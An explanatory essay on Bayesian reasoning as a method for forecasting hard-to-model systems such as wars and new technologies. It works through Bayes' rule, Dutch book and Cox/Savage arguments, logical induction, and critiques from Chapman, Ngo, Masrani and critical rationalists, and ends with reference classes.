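# Bayesian reasoning as a method for forecasting complex, hard-to-model systems

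## What the Bayesian worldview is and what it claims

Bayesianism is a family of views about belief and evidence named after Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century English clergyman. Its adherents treat belief as a matter of degree. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone who is fairly sure that it will rain tomorrow might have a credence of 0.8. When new evidence arrives, the credence should change, and a theorem of probability determines by how much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, some of the core ideas appear in Bayes's 1763 paper.

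Statisticians have long used Bayesian mathematics. The rationalist community, a loose network of writers and researchers around the website LessWrong, has turned it into a general outlook. Its members assign probabilities even to questions for which nobody has a model that others trust, such as whether a war will break out or when a technology will arrive. The core claim, according to LessWrong's *Bayesianism* page, is that probabilities are subjective degrees of belief, often measured by a person's willingness to bet.

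The main rival account is frequentism, which defines an event's probability as the share of cases in which it would occur over a long run of repetitions. A coin can be tossed many times, but the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that nobody can hold the same presidential election many times and count the winners. Someone betting on the result still needs a probability and a rule for changing it when a new poll comes in.

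### Bayes' rule

Arbital's *High-speed intro to Bayes's rule*, a tutorial on a website of mathematical explanations, works through a screening test. One patient in five has a disease. A chemical strip turns black for 90% of the sick patients and 30% of the healthy ones. The problem is to find the probability that a patient whose strip has turned black is sick.

The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence comes in. Here it is 20%, or odds of 1:4, one sick patient for every four healthy ones. The likelihood ratio (also known as the Bayes factor) is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other, here 90% over 30%, which is 3. The posterior is the probability after the evidence, and Bayes' rule links the three quantities:

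posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

(1:4) × (3:1) = 3:4

Odds of 3:4 mean three chances in seven, or 43%. Counting patients gives the same result. Among 100 patients, 20 are sick, and 18 of them turn the strip black. The other 80 are healthy, and 24 of them also turn it black. So 18 of the 42 black strips belong to sick patients. A black strip raises the probability of disease from 20% to 43%, so the patient is still more likely to be healthy than sick.

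Only the ratio of the evidence's probabilities under the two hypotheses matters, so a strip that turned black for 45% of the sick and 15% of the healthy would give the same answer. The rule also handles more than two hypotheses and more than one piece of evidence. In an example from Arbital, a bathtub is full of coins, of which half are fair, a third land heads 25% of the time and a sixth land heads 75% of the time. Someone draws a coin and flips heads, tails, heads. The starting odds are 3:2:1. Each head multiplies them by 2:1:3 and each tail by 2:3:1, which gives 24:6:9, or 8:2:3, so the probability that the coin is fair rises from 50% to about 62%.

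The three kinds of coin make up the hypothesis set, the list of possible explanations among which a reasoner divides probability. In the puzzle, this list is complete by design. Outside puzzles, forecasters have to write the list themselves without knowing whether it is complete, and no amount of evidence will shift probability to an explanation they left out.

### From Ramsey to LessWrong

Pierre-Simon Laplace was the first to build a systematic framework on Bayes's insight, and he applied it to astronomy, population statistics and the law. Writers in that tradition did not carefully distinguish chances in the world from a person's confidence. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, and Bruno de Finetti, an Italian statistician, independently drew that distinction sharply. Galavotti, in *The notion of subjective probability in the works of Ramsey*, treats the decade from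 the mid-1920s as the crucial one. Ramsey wrote "Truth and Probability" in 1926 (published in 1931, after his death), and de Finetti gave his Paris lectures in 1935 and published them in 1937. Both men tied credences, or degrees of belief, to betting, and argued that a person whose credences break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

De Finetti went furthest, holding that probabilities exist only as somebody's uncertainty and are not properties of coins or elections. The blog post *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part I)* takes its title from the 1974 preface to his *Theory of Probability*, where he put those words in capitals.

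The American physicist E. T. Jaynes reached the same mathematics without using bets. Following the physicist Richard Cox, he set out three requirements for any sensible measure of plausibility and derived the rules of probability from them. *The Next Swan*, a LessWrong essay that prefers Ramsey's approach, acknowledges that the Cox-Jaynes version is the one Bayesians widely use. Jaynes subtitled his main book *The Logic of Science* because he saw probability theory as an extension of logic to cases where the premises are uncertain.

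Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and an admirer of Jaynes, turned this theory of inference into a personal discipline. Starting in 2006, he wrote a series of essays, now on LessWrong, that fill more than a thousand pages when collected. In them he urges readers to notice weak evidence as well as strong, and to reach conclusions before the evidence is good enough for a scientific journal. He did not think this was easy, and in *Science Isn't Strict Enough* he warns that an experiment will usually correct a scientist's mistake, but that for someone reasoning by Bayes on thin evidence, a single error in a hundred steps "can carry you anywhere".

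The Center for Applied Rationality, a Berkeley nonprofit founded in 2012, taught habits in this spirit at workshops. Julia Galef, one of its founders, said in an exchange reproduced in Yudkowsky's *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking* (2018) that there is one correct model in theory, but no single rule can approximate it in practice, so people look for collections of tricks that seem to bring them closer.

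### Karnofsky's "Bayesian mindset"

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drafted a short description of these tricks, *Bayesian Mindset*, in early 2021. The essay starts from an ideal in which every decision rests on probabilities and values. For example, a traveller with a 1% chance of needing a refund on a $500 airfare should not pay $10 to insure it, because the expected refund is only $5. Karnofsky grants that hardly anyone can make real decisions this way and recommends three practices that approximate the ideal.

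One aim of the Bayesian worldview is to connect opinions to observations. "This bill is bad for America" could mean many things. Karnofsky translates it into a prediction that the bill will bring a debt crisis, a recession or inflation above 3% within two years. Two people can then find out whether they disagree. Some statements can't be translated this way, because the speaker was expressing loyalty to a group or trying to sound wise.

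Then one assigns probabilities to the observations. Karnofsky does this with an imaginary ticket that pays $100 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. The most you would pay for the ticket sets the low end of your credence, and the least you would sell it for sets the high end. This is his answer to the many people who would object that a figure such as 20% needs either data in which the event happened about 20% of the time or a tested statistical model. His own example was whether fully self-driving cars would be on sale by 2030. He would never have paid $80 for that ticket or sold it for $20, so his credence was somewhere between 20% and 80%, and he could start at 50% until he had looked into the question.

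The remaining practice is assigning values, such as stating how much a one-percentage-point reduction in unemployment is worth, in the same units as whatever one would give up to achieve it. Karnofsky considers this the least practical of the three and thinks it is worthwhile mainly in government policy and in recommendations to donors, where the stakes justify a lot of laborious guessing.

Bayes' rule hardly appears in the essay. Karnofsky says he chose the word "Bayesian" to side against frequentism in the old dispute over whether people may write down a probability based only on their own judgement. He has seldom seen anyone apply the rule explicitly to questions of this kind. Parts of the rationalist community don't write down many probabilities either, which he thinks is a mistake for anyone who holds up the calculation as an ideal.

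He also describes opinions that the method handles badly. An experienced manager may expect trouble from an organisation chart that gives one person two bosses, because successful organisations rarely look like that, but be unable to say what will go wrong. Such an opinion may be quite informative, and someone who counts only predictions will give it too little weight.

### Weak and strong Bayesianism

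A person can accept Bayesianism in a weak or a strong form. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, opens *Against strong bayesianism* (2020) by quoting this distinction from a pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist (2017). Weak Bayesianism is the opinion that Bayesian methods are very often the right tool in statistics and machine learning. Strong Bayesianism is the view that Bayesian inference is the single correct way to do statistics, science and inductive reasoning in general. On the strong view, Bayesian inference is the "aspirin in willow bark", the active ingredient in any reasoning that works, whether or not the reasoner has heard of it. The blogger attributed the strong view to Jaynes and Yudkowsky and called it dead wrong, but allowed that the weak view may well be true.

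Several LessWrong readers objected that the strong view is a strawman, and pointed to *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking*, which Yudkowsky published the following year. He compares Bayes' rule to the Carnot cycle, which sets the maximum efficiency for any heat engine even though nobody can build an engine that reaches it. He also compares it to the shortest path through a maze. That path exists even if a lost walker does better to follow the wall, and knowing it exists may prompt the walker to look for a better method. Likewise, he argues, no method can extract more evidence from an observation than its likelihood ratio contains. The essay shows that Yudkowsky doesn't tell people to compute posteriors all day, but he still holds to the single standard that nostalgebraist had objected to.

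nostalgebraist's reply was that most practical problems do not even fit the form that the standard requires. A reasoner would need credences in every relevant statement and a map of how all the statements bear on one another. People know a great many logical connections without having any such map. If California is a US state in 2100, then the United States exists in 2100; everybody knows this, and yet somebody who answers the two questions separately may well give both 98%.

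A commenter showed how to fix this case by treating the two statements as independent, removing the impossible combination (California is a state but the United States does not exist), and rescaling the remaining probabilities. The probability that the United States exists rises to 99.96% and the probability that California is a state falls to 97.96%, which seems reasonable. nostalgebraist then applied the same fix to longer chains, in which each statement implies the next and all of them start at 70%. The probability of the last statement rises to 95% in a chain of three and 99.988% in a chain of ten, although nobody has learned anything new about the world. The commenter replied that a one-sided supply of such connections is like evidence from an adversary, which would fool any method. That may be true, but a person still has to choose which connections to look for, and Bayes' rule doesn't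 help with that choice.

### What makes a system hard to model

These worries hardly arise for a casino game. An American roulette wheel has 38 pockets, so a bet on one number wins with probability 1/38, or about 2.6%. Thousands of earlier spins resemble the next one. The bets don't affect the ball, the rules don't change, and every possible outcome is printed on the table. A player who suspects a crooked wheel can calculate the likelihood ratio from a record of spins.

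A war differs in all of these respects. Few past wars closely resemble it, and experts disagree about which ones do. Forecasts feed back into events because governments read them and act on them. A confident prediction of invasion, for example, may lead allies to send troops that prevent it. The rules also change, as when a new weapon makes the lessons of the previous war obsolete, and some of the causes are known to only a few people or to no one. A new technology raises much the same difficulties. Before fully self-driving cars go on sale, there are no earlier launches of them to count, investment depends partly on what investors expect, and a regulator can quickly change the outcome.

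Bayes' rule applies to wars as well as to games of chance, but someone forecasting a war has to guess the inputs. Suppose the prior odds of an invasion are 1:9 and troops then gather at the border. If troops are three times as likely to gather before a real attack as for a bluff, the posterior probability of an invasion is 25%. If they are ten times as likely, it is 53%. Honest, well-informed people could defend either ratio, and Bayes' rule does not determine which is correct.

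Most questions fall between the roulette wheel and the war. An election cannot be rerun, but forecasters can use polls and the results of many earlier elections. The best-known successes of explicit Bayesian calculation are closer to the roulette wheel. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites Alan Turing and I. J. Good's work on the German Enigma code and the search for Air France 447, which crashed in the Atlantic in 2009. Both problems were very hard, but the searchers could divide the seabed into areas and give each one a probability, and the wreck would not move in response to the search.

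### Three claims and two criticisms

Enthusiasts tend to defend the worldview as a single package. It contains at least three claims:

1. Bayes' rule describes ideal reasoning.
2. Habits that people take from it improve human judgement.
3. Numbers that people give without a trusted model still carry predictive information.

A person can accept any one of these claims and doubt the others. A mathematician might accept everything about the ideal reasoner but see no reason to think that a person's estimate of a 20% chance of war means anything. A gifted forecaster might produce excellent probability estimates without having heard of Bayes.

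The claim about ideal reasoning has to be judged by argument, mainly about the coherence theorems, a family of proofs that includes Ramsey's and de Finetti's argument from bets. No forecasting record could establish it. The claim also lends little support to the other two, because a reasoner with unlimited memory and computing time may be a poor guide for one with limited amounts of both. Ngo argues that an ideal Bayesian of the fullest kind simulates every logically possible universe, and that by default we shouldn't expect an operation so unlike thinking to teach us much about thinking.

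Whether the habits help depends on how people use them. One example on Arbital is from 1942, when Earl Warren, testifying about Japanese-Americans in California, called the absence of any sabotage the most ominous sign of all. Anyone who writes down the likelihood ratio can see the error. A quiet period must be more likely if there are no saboteurs than if saboteurs are waiting, so the quiet can only lower the probability of a plot. The correction needs no exact figures. But people with no stake in the matter made it decades later, so it doesn't show how often the habit would have stopped someone in Warren's position from making the same mistake.

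People who forecast well might provide better evidence. Arbital quotes Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner on superforecasters, whom the Good Judgment Project selected for top accuracy in its forecasting tournaments. Tetlock and Gardner write that many superforecasters know Bayes' theorem but few calculate with it, and that it matters more that they keep adjusting their views in proportion to the evidence. Arbital presents this as a reason to learn the rule. We would see the same pattern, however, if numerate, open-minded people forecast well for other reasons and also happened to know some probability theory.

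The claim about numbers without a model is the easiest to test, because forecasts can be checked against what happens. Karnofsky thinks there is a good case for it. He reports that training quickly improves most people's calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often events happen. When a well-calibrated person gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. He also points to the blogger Scott Alexander, whose yearly predictions about world events and his own life have been impressively calibrated, apparently without much quantitative data. This is encouraging, but predicting a mix of politics and one's own plans is quite different from predicting a war or the effects of an unprecedented technology. Karnofsky describes the mindset as a social technology with "a thin track record, so far".

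Critics of the worldview make two main charges. The first, which Ngo voices through a literal-minded agnostic, is that the usable advice is common sense, such as starting from base rates and changing one's mind when the evidence changes, and doesn't depend on Bayes' theorem. The second is that the method produces false confidence when every hypothesis under consideration is wrong because, as Ngo argues in his later essay *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, the mathematics suits only simple cases where exactly one listed hypothesis is exactly true.

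## Deciding whether to use numbers at all

A forecaster asked whether a war will start this year can answer "probably not" or "15%". People may then ask where the 15% came from. The oldest defence of giving a number anyway rests on a group of proofs, not on anyone's forecasting record. The proofs show that degrees of belief lead to trouble if they don't follow the rules of probability.

### The Dutch book

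Suppose Anna thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and also a 60% chance of no rain. She would then consider 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. If a bookmaker sells her both, she pays $1.20 and gets back $1 whatever the weather, so she loses 20 cents. If she had instead given each a 40% chance, the bookmaker could have bought both tickets from her for 80 cents and collected $1. The bookmaker can guarantee a profit in this way unless her two probabilities add up to 100%. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees her a loss a Dutch book.

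The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the three rules that the general theorem covers. No credence may be below 0. A logical truth must have a credence of 1. If two claims can't both be true, the credence that one or the other is true must equal the sum of their separate credences. A bookmaker can construct a sure loss for anyone whose betting prices break one of these rules. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse, that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss to someone who follows the rules, so Anna can protect herself from such a loss by following them.

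The argument so far covers only Anna's credences at a single moment. To extend it to Bayes' rule as a way of changing them, the bookmaker has to trade with her both before and after she sees new evidence. In the screening test described earlier, 20% of patients are sick, 42% of strips turn black, and a black strip should raise the probability of sickness to 43%. Anna accepts these figures but plans to jump to 60% if the strip turns black. Before the test, the bookmaker pays her 43 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the patient is sick, and they agree to cancel the sale if the strip stays white. He also sells her, for 4.2 cents, a ticket that pays 10 cents if the strip turns black. If it does, he sells the first ticket back to her for 60 cents. She loses 17 cents on that ticket and makes 5.8 cents on the other, for a net loss of 11.2 cents. If the strip stays white, she loses the 4.2 cents she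 paid for the second ticket.

Ramsey and de Finetti both saw the fault in Anna's credences as a kind of inconsistency, which is a better explanation than the threat of losing money. She values a certain dollar at $1.20 when it comes as two tickets and at $1 when it comes as a banknote. The bookmaker only exposes this inconsistency. The threat of losing money can't be the fault, because Anna can refuse to bet and may never meet a clever bookmaker. A friendly one could even reverse the trades and give her a sure profit, which the philosopher Alan Hájek used to build a parallel "Czech book" argument.

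### Cox's and Savage's theorems

Richard Cox avoided bets altogether. Van Horn (2017), in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, lists the assumptions in one modern version of his theorem:

- The plausibility of a claim, given some information, is a single real number.
- Logically equivalent claims are equally plausible, and nothing is more plausible than a logical truth.
- The plausibility of "not A" depends only on the plausibility of A, and doesn't rise when A's rises.
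- The plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of B and that of A given B, and varies smoothly with both.
- The plausibilities that occur come arbitrarily close to every possible combination of three values.

Anyone who accepts all five is committed to a system equivalent to probability theory, because the plausibilities can be rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and obey the usual laws of probability.

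Critics have objected to each assumption. Glenn Shafer, who developed a rival theory of evidence, rejects the use of a single number, among other assumptions. The last assumption requires infinitely many claims, but a forecaster's list of outcomes is normally finite. In *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, Halpern (1999) constructed a finite system that meets strong versions of the conditions on "not" and "and" but isn't equivalent to probability. In *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, Halpern found several sets of assumptions that would rescue the theorem but judged all of them "rather strong and, arguably, not natural".

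Van Horn offers a repair that holds in finite cases. It uses four requirements, including that neither irrelevant information nor the mere definition of a new term may change a plausibility. From these he derives the probabilities themselves as well as the rules for combining them. The probability of a claim is the share of the cases consistent with the premise in which the claim is true. If a forecaster knows only that at least one of two countries will mobilise, three cases remain (the first country, the second, or both). The first country mobilises in two of them, so the probability that it mobilises is 2/3. This method requires her to put everything she knows into the premise as statements. Van Horn leaves open whether "soft" knowledge, such as a tendency for two things to go together, can take that form. Most of what an expert knows about either army is soft in this sense, and an estimate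 that leaves it out is of little use.

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the American statistician Leonard Savage started from choices between acts, each of which has some outcome in every possible state of the world. He assumed that a person can rank all the acts consistently. His best-known axiom, the sure-thing principle, is that if two acts have the same outcome in some states, those states shouldn't affect which act the person prefers. From this and several more technical axioms, he proved that such a person chooses as if she had one set of probabilities and one scale of values, and always took the act with the highest expected value.

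Savage's theorem gives both probabilities and a rule for using them. But like the Dutch book argument, it derives beliefs from preferences. Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, points out that preferences don't clearly belong to the theory of knowledge. For example, someone could have reasonable beliefs about the weather but odd preferences among lottery tickets.

### What coherence leaves open

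A forecaster might say every Friday for a year that there is a 99% chance of invasion by the next Friday and a 1% chance of none. His probabilities are coherent, so no bookmaker can construct a sure loss for him, but he will still lose money because his forecasts are wrong. The theorems rule out giving both outcomes a 60% chance, but they don't help a forecaster decide whether to give invasion a 99% or a 1% chance.

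Savage also limited his theory to "small worlds", artificially simplified problems in which a person can list the relevant states and the consequences of each act. He contrasted "look before you leap" with "cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken to its extreme, the first proverb would have a person survey every possible state of the world and choose a single plan for the rest of her life. He thought this ridiculous, and doubted that anybody could plan a picnic or play a game of chess that way. Roulette is already a small world, but a war becomes one only after somebody has decided what to leave out, and Savage had no general account of how to do that well.

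Even in a small world, nobody can fully meet the requirements of coherence. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from arithmetic, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of it as that 1 + 1 = 2. A person who hasn't calculated the digit would sensibly give the claim a probability of 10%. This is the problem of logical omniscience, and it also arises outside mathematics. An analyst may have rail timetables, fuel figures and weather records that together imply no offensive can start before May. When she works this out, her probability for an earlier offensive should fall without any new evidence, and Bayes' rule has no step for that.

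Garrabrant and colleagues respond by weakening the Dutch book standard, which rules out any set of bets that guarantees a profit. In their scheme, called logical induction, a reasoner's credences are the prices in a market where a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. Traders try to profit from these prices while a slow process of deduction proves theorems one at a time. The scheme requires only that no trader whose strategy a computer can work out reasonably quickly can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. The researchers built an algorithm that meets this requirement. It learns to give about 10% to "this digit is a 7" for distant digits that it has no quick way of predicting, and its credences become fully coherent in the limit of infinite time. They describe it as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", because it uses its resources inefficiently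 and gives no useful guarantee of how soon its credences become good.

People disagree about whether logical induction still counts as Bayesian. In the LessWrong dialogue *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma*, a defender of frequentism and a defender of Bayesianism agreed in a closing statement that Bayesianism strictly applies only where computation is unlimited. The defender of Bayesianism also considered logical induction closer to frequentism, because it makes many strategies compete without requiring any of them to be rational.

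### A law or a tool

Yudkowsky would accept much of this but deny that it damages his view. He sees Bayes' rule as a law, like the limit on a heat engine's efficiency, rather than an instruction to calculate. In *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking* he argues that no other update has a higher expected score than the Bayesian one, even for people who lack the computing power to make the Bayesian update. He suggests that people who dislike ideals should treat this simply as a fact.

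This answers the objection that the calculation is too hard, but the expectation comes from the forecaster's own probabilities, which may be wrong. Suppose she gives each of a series of coups a 90% chance, and her score is the squared gap between her forecast and the outcome (1 if the coup happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. She expects to average 0.09 and expects no other forecast to do better. If only 20% of the coups happen, she averages 0.65, whereas she would have averaged 0.25 by saying 50% every time. She would have done better to ignore her own probabilities, even though using them gave her the best expected score.

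Yudkowsky's maze also shows the risk of imitating the ideal only in part. A walker who has been following the wall and jumps it once, because the other turn looks shorter, may circle forever. A forecaster who replaces one of several sound habits with an exact calculation could make a similar mistake, and nothing in the law indicates when that will happen.

The law may also be less general than Yudkowsky believes. The LessWrong post *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* disputes that any theorem he relies on proves it in full generality. One reader of the dialogue between the two schools brought up Abraham Wald's complete class theorems, which are among the strongest results on Yudkowsky's side. Roughly, if no other procedure beats a statistical procedure across the board, a Bayesian with some prior would have done the same thing. This supports the claim that successful methods have a Bayesian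 description, but it is less help to a forecaster, who would need to know which prior to use before making the forecast.

### The charge of triviality

If nobody can follow Bayes' rule exactly, it may offer ordinary people only good advice they already had. David Chapman, a writer with a background in AI research, makes this charge in his online book, *Meaningness*. He had watched a video in which Julia Galef explained how Bayes' rule had changed her thinking but conceded that occasions for using the formula are rare. Chapman summarised the remaining advice as "don't be so sure of your beliefs" and a reminder to be less sure when contrary evidence turns up. He calls this common sense and can't see how the formula helps. He strongly favours teaching probability, but by counting cases, after which he thinks Bayes' rule is obvious and not especially important.

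Chapman also worries that the formula does harm, because people become too confident in their opinions when they think mathematics supports them. His evidence is weak, since it is only his impression of the Bayesians he has met online. This complaint is still more serious than his other one, that the advice is obvious, because obvious advice does little harm.

In *Against strong bayesianism*, Ngo argues that the suggestive names of Bayesian concepts hide how much we rely on intuition to apply the ideal reasoner's methods in real life. In his dialogue, Alice tries to imitate an ideal Bayesian exactly. She proposes to ignore old evidence, since an ideal Bayesian has already absorbed it. She also offers to consider that a demon is deceiving her, to calculate her credences to as many digits as possible, and to stop testing hypotheses by making predictions. Bob, the Bayesian, talks her out of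 each proposal. His reasons are sensible, but they come from common sense rather than the theory. Similarly, an analyst who says she has "updated on the troop movements" may sound as if she only did arithmetic, but she also had to judge how often troops gather for a bluff.

Ngo still accepts that a credence should depend on prior beliefs and evidence, and that a scoring rule is the right test of its quality. He wants each such idea to be judged on its own merits, not on proofs about an ideal. Two readers of his essay reported opposite experiences. One had worked on a company's spelling checker and recognised that its tangled code was multiplying a prior by evidence. Two exponents that should have matched did not, and investigating the mismatch revealed that some of the test data had leaked into the training data. The other reader had spent a decade as a data journalist and had very rarely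 found Bayesian inference useful for working out what was true. Their experiences may have differed mostly because the spelling checker already used numbers.

Tyrrell McAllister replied to Chapman with a list of lessons, *What Bayesianism taught me*. One is that absence of evidence is evidence of absence, the point that Earl Warren missed. In the screening test, the strip stays white for 58 of every 100 patients, and only 2 of those 58, or 3.4%, are sick. Another lesson is that nobody can expect evidence to move their estimate in a particular direction on average. A patient's probability of being sick starts at 20%, and the test has a 42% chance of raising it to 43% and a 58% chance of lowering it to 3.4%. The average of the two results, weighted by their chances, is 20%. So an analyst who puts the probability of a coup at 20% and says that next month's news is bound to raise it has contradicted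 herself, and should raise her estimate now.

McAllister also claims that Karl Popper's principles of good explanation follow from Bayes' rule. This is partly right, because Bayes' rule explains why risky predictions earn more credit when they succeed. Suppose one economist predicts inflation of between 2% and 3%, while another has a theory that fits any figure from 0% to 10% equally well. A result of 2.5% favours the first economist by ten to one, and a result of 6% refutes her. But Bayes' rule doesn't fully explain the demand that a good explanation be "hard to vary", which the physicist David Deutsch has made prominent. Two explanations can make identical predictions even if the details of one could be swapped at will. Their likelihood ratio is then 1, so only their priors can favour one over the other.

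McAllister had called it a mistake to be impressed by the saying that the plural of anecdote is not data, since anecdotes are evidence too. Some readers thought this lesson did harm. They replied that the saying is a useful guard, because people choose which anecdotes to tell and listeners nearly always give them too much weight. A numerical example shows how both sides can be right. If people praise a worthless food supplement 95% as often as they praise an effective one, a testimonial raises a 10% credence that the supplement works to 10.5%, so it is evidence, but weak enough for a busy person to ignore.

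McAllister successfully rebuts the charge that the theory is only common sense, since educated people do say things that contradict it. But the lessons are about the direction or rough size of a change, so a person could learn them all without ever writing down a probability.

In *On first looking into Chapman's "Pop Bayesianism"*, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that Bayesianism seems obvious only to people who have forgotten the alternatives, which are to treat every claim as either proven or worthless, or to believe nothing because nothing is certain. As a medical student, he had discussed whether to commit a man who had made vaguely suicidal remarks. Another student wanted the man committed if there was "any chance" that he would shoot himself. Alexander pointed out that there is some chance anyone might, and the student laughed. Chapman answered that if Bayesianism means only avoiding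 such errors, the term is nearly vacuous. He is right about the term, but the hospital story still counts against his objection because it shows an intelligent person abandoning degrees of belief when a patient's liberty depended on them.

### Made-up statistics

In *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics*, also from 2013, Alexander argues for using actual figures. A student at a rationality workshop had refused to put a number on the chance that his computer would break down that month, because he would be making it up. Alexander answers that an invented 5% still reflects the knowledge that computers seldom break. If the true figure is 20%, the guess is off by 15 points, whereas a number picked at random between 0 and 100 would be off by 34 points on average.

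Doing better than random numbers is easy, and Alexander concedes that the harder comparison is with intuition. To make it, he uses a well-known problem about mammograms. In the usual version, 1% of the women tested have breast cancer, the test detects 80% of cancers, and it gives a false alarm for 9.6% of healthy women. A woman with a positive result then has a 7.8% chance of cancer, but most doctors guess about 80%. Now suppose a doctor has forgotten how common the disease is and makes up a figure. If she guesses 5%, she calculates a 30% chance of cancer. Even if she guesses 10%, ten times too high, she gets 48%, which is still much closer to the right answer than her colleagues' guess.

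This argument is good for cases like the mammogram, where somebody has measured the test's accuracy and only one input is a guess. It is much weaker when every input is a guess. For an invasion, a careful analyst might accept any prior from 2% to 20% and any likelihood ratio for the troop movements from 2 to 10. The posterior then ranges from 4% to 71%. She has learned that her evidence doesn't settle the matter, but she would be foolish to report the midpoint as a finding. Running the calculation with the lowest and highest inputs she would defend takes a minute, and if her decision is the same at both ends, rough numbers are good enough.

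Alexander recommends consulting both calculation and intuition, because they fail in different ways. He warns that calculating with invented numbers can lead people into Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny probability of an enormous reward seems to justify giving everything to a cult. Intuition is good at avoiding that mistake but bad at judging scale, so people will pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as 200,000.

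### The critical rationalists

Critical rationalists, a school of Popper's followers, reject the practice of assigning probabilities to beliefs. They hold that knowledge grows when people guess at explanations and criticise the guesses, and that no amount of evidence makes a theory probable. Deutsch, the best-known living critical rationalist, has argued that credences can't measure what makes a scientific theory good. If they did, a credence of 0.9 in "the sun is powered by nuclear fusion" would give its denial a score of 0.1, even though the denial explains nothing. This is a fair objection to ranking explanations by probability, but forecasters need the probabilities of events. Someone deciding whether to insure a ship needs to know how likely war is, even if "no war" explains nothing.

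Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg criticize forecasting itself, arguing that probabilities not derived from data aren't comparable with those that are. Masrani, who researches Bayesian machine learning, does not object to Bayesian statistics. In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* (2020), he objects to the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate, based on expert views, of a roughly one in two chance that AI would outperform humans at almost every task within a century. Masrani imagines replying that he is an expert too and puts the chance at 0.00001%. A heckler then shouts a figure a thousand times greater than one half. Masrani concludes that nobody learns anything from such an exchange because numbers have replaced arguments.

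The rules of probability exclude the heckler's figure, which is above 1, but choosing between the other two takes evidence. The progress of AI since 2020 should have astonished anyone who held 0.00001% then, but not anyone who held 50%. Masrani is right that the bare figures taught nobody anything at the time, and that Ord's reasons were more valuable than his number. But a forecaster who gives a number as well as reasons is easier to hold to account than one who gives only reasons.

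Bayesians can give a more exact answer on comparability. Suppose one coin has landed heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses, and another has never been tossed and may be biased to any degree. The probability of heads is 50% for both, and a gambler betting on a single toss has no reason to prefer either. If each coin then lands heads three times in a row, the probability rises to 50.1% for the first coin. For the second, it rises to 80%, assuming every degree of bias was equally likely at the start. The two 50% figures are therefore comparable as betting odds, but they rest on very different amounts of evidence. A forecaster who writes only "50%" hides this difference, which is the one Masrani cares about. She can fix this by also saying what would change her mind and by how much.

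Masrani's alternative is to decide without probabilities, by inventing options, criticising them and taking whichever survives. Alexander had imagined a president who refuses to act as a flying saucer approaches because he has no model of aliens. A real president would alert the army and not the banana plantations, Alexander argued, which implies a judgement about what is likely. Masrani replies that the president simply sees that alerting the plantations would accomplish nothing, but that is itself a judgement about what is likely, made without a number. Masrani's method does better on another example, because expected-value calculations can't add to the list of options they start from. When a friend asked him whether to quit a job, the two of them came up with part-time work and a leave of absence instead of weighing quitting against staying.

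The Bayesians' best reply is the forecasting record. In Tetlock's tournaments, superforecasters gave probabilities for unprecedented events and did much better than chance. Tim Minto, one of the very best, made hundreds of updates without once using Bayes' theorem. Masrani takes this as evidence that the skill is correcting one's errors and has little to do with the theorem. That seems right, but Minto still produced accurate numerical forecasts without a formula. Masrani's remaining defence is that only a select few can do this, and that anyone else's number measures only how confident they feel. Experiments on training and on the precision of forecasts can test that claim.

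## Listing the hypotheses and setting starting probabilities

A forecaster needs a specific question before assigning probabilities. Someone who worries that "nuclear war is getting closer" has to turn this into a prediction, as Karnofsky did with "This bill is bad for America", and give it a deadline. The question could be whether any state or group will attack an enemy with a nuclear weapon before 6 December 2036.

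She also needs a test that settles the answer. Governments might disagree about whether a warning shot over the open sea was an attack. A weapon might go off by accident, or terrorists might use ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. If she decides in advance which of these count and who will judge, nobody can reinterpret the question later to suit their forecast. Each restriction makes the question easier to settle but may take it further from her original worry, since a conventional war could kill millions of people and the answer would still be no. She may need several questions to cover that worry.

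The wording of a question can also leave out possible answers. *G.A. Barnard* (2015), a blog post, reproduces a debate among statisticians, published in 1962, in which Leonard Savage gave the example "What is the melting point of californium?" A list of temperatures would not cover every possibility, because californium might turn directly into gas or soften gradually like glass. Similarly, "When will the president resign?" leaves out the possibility that the president never resigns. Adding "not before the deadline" to the list of answers fixes this.

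### The outside view

The forecaster then needs a starting probability. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky distinguished between predicting a case from its own details, which Kahneman later called the inside view, and predicting it from the record of similar cases, which he called the outside view. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman recalls a team in Israel he worked with to write a school textbook. Its members, including an expert on curricula, expected to finish in about two years. When Kahneman asked the expert how similar teams had fared, he said about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team finished the book in eight years.

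The similar cases make up a reference class, and the share of them in which the event happened is the base rate. Kahneman and Tversky recommended starting from the class average and moving towards the inside view only as far as its past accuracy justifies. Suppose textbooks take 8.5 years to finish on average, a team expects to finish in 2, and such estimates have a correlation of 0.2 with actual times. The team should then move a fifth of the way from 8.5 to 2, which gives 7.2 years.

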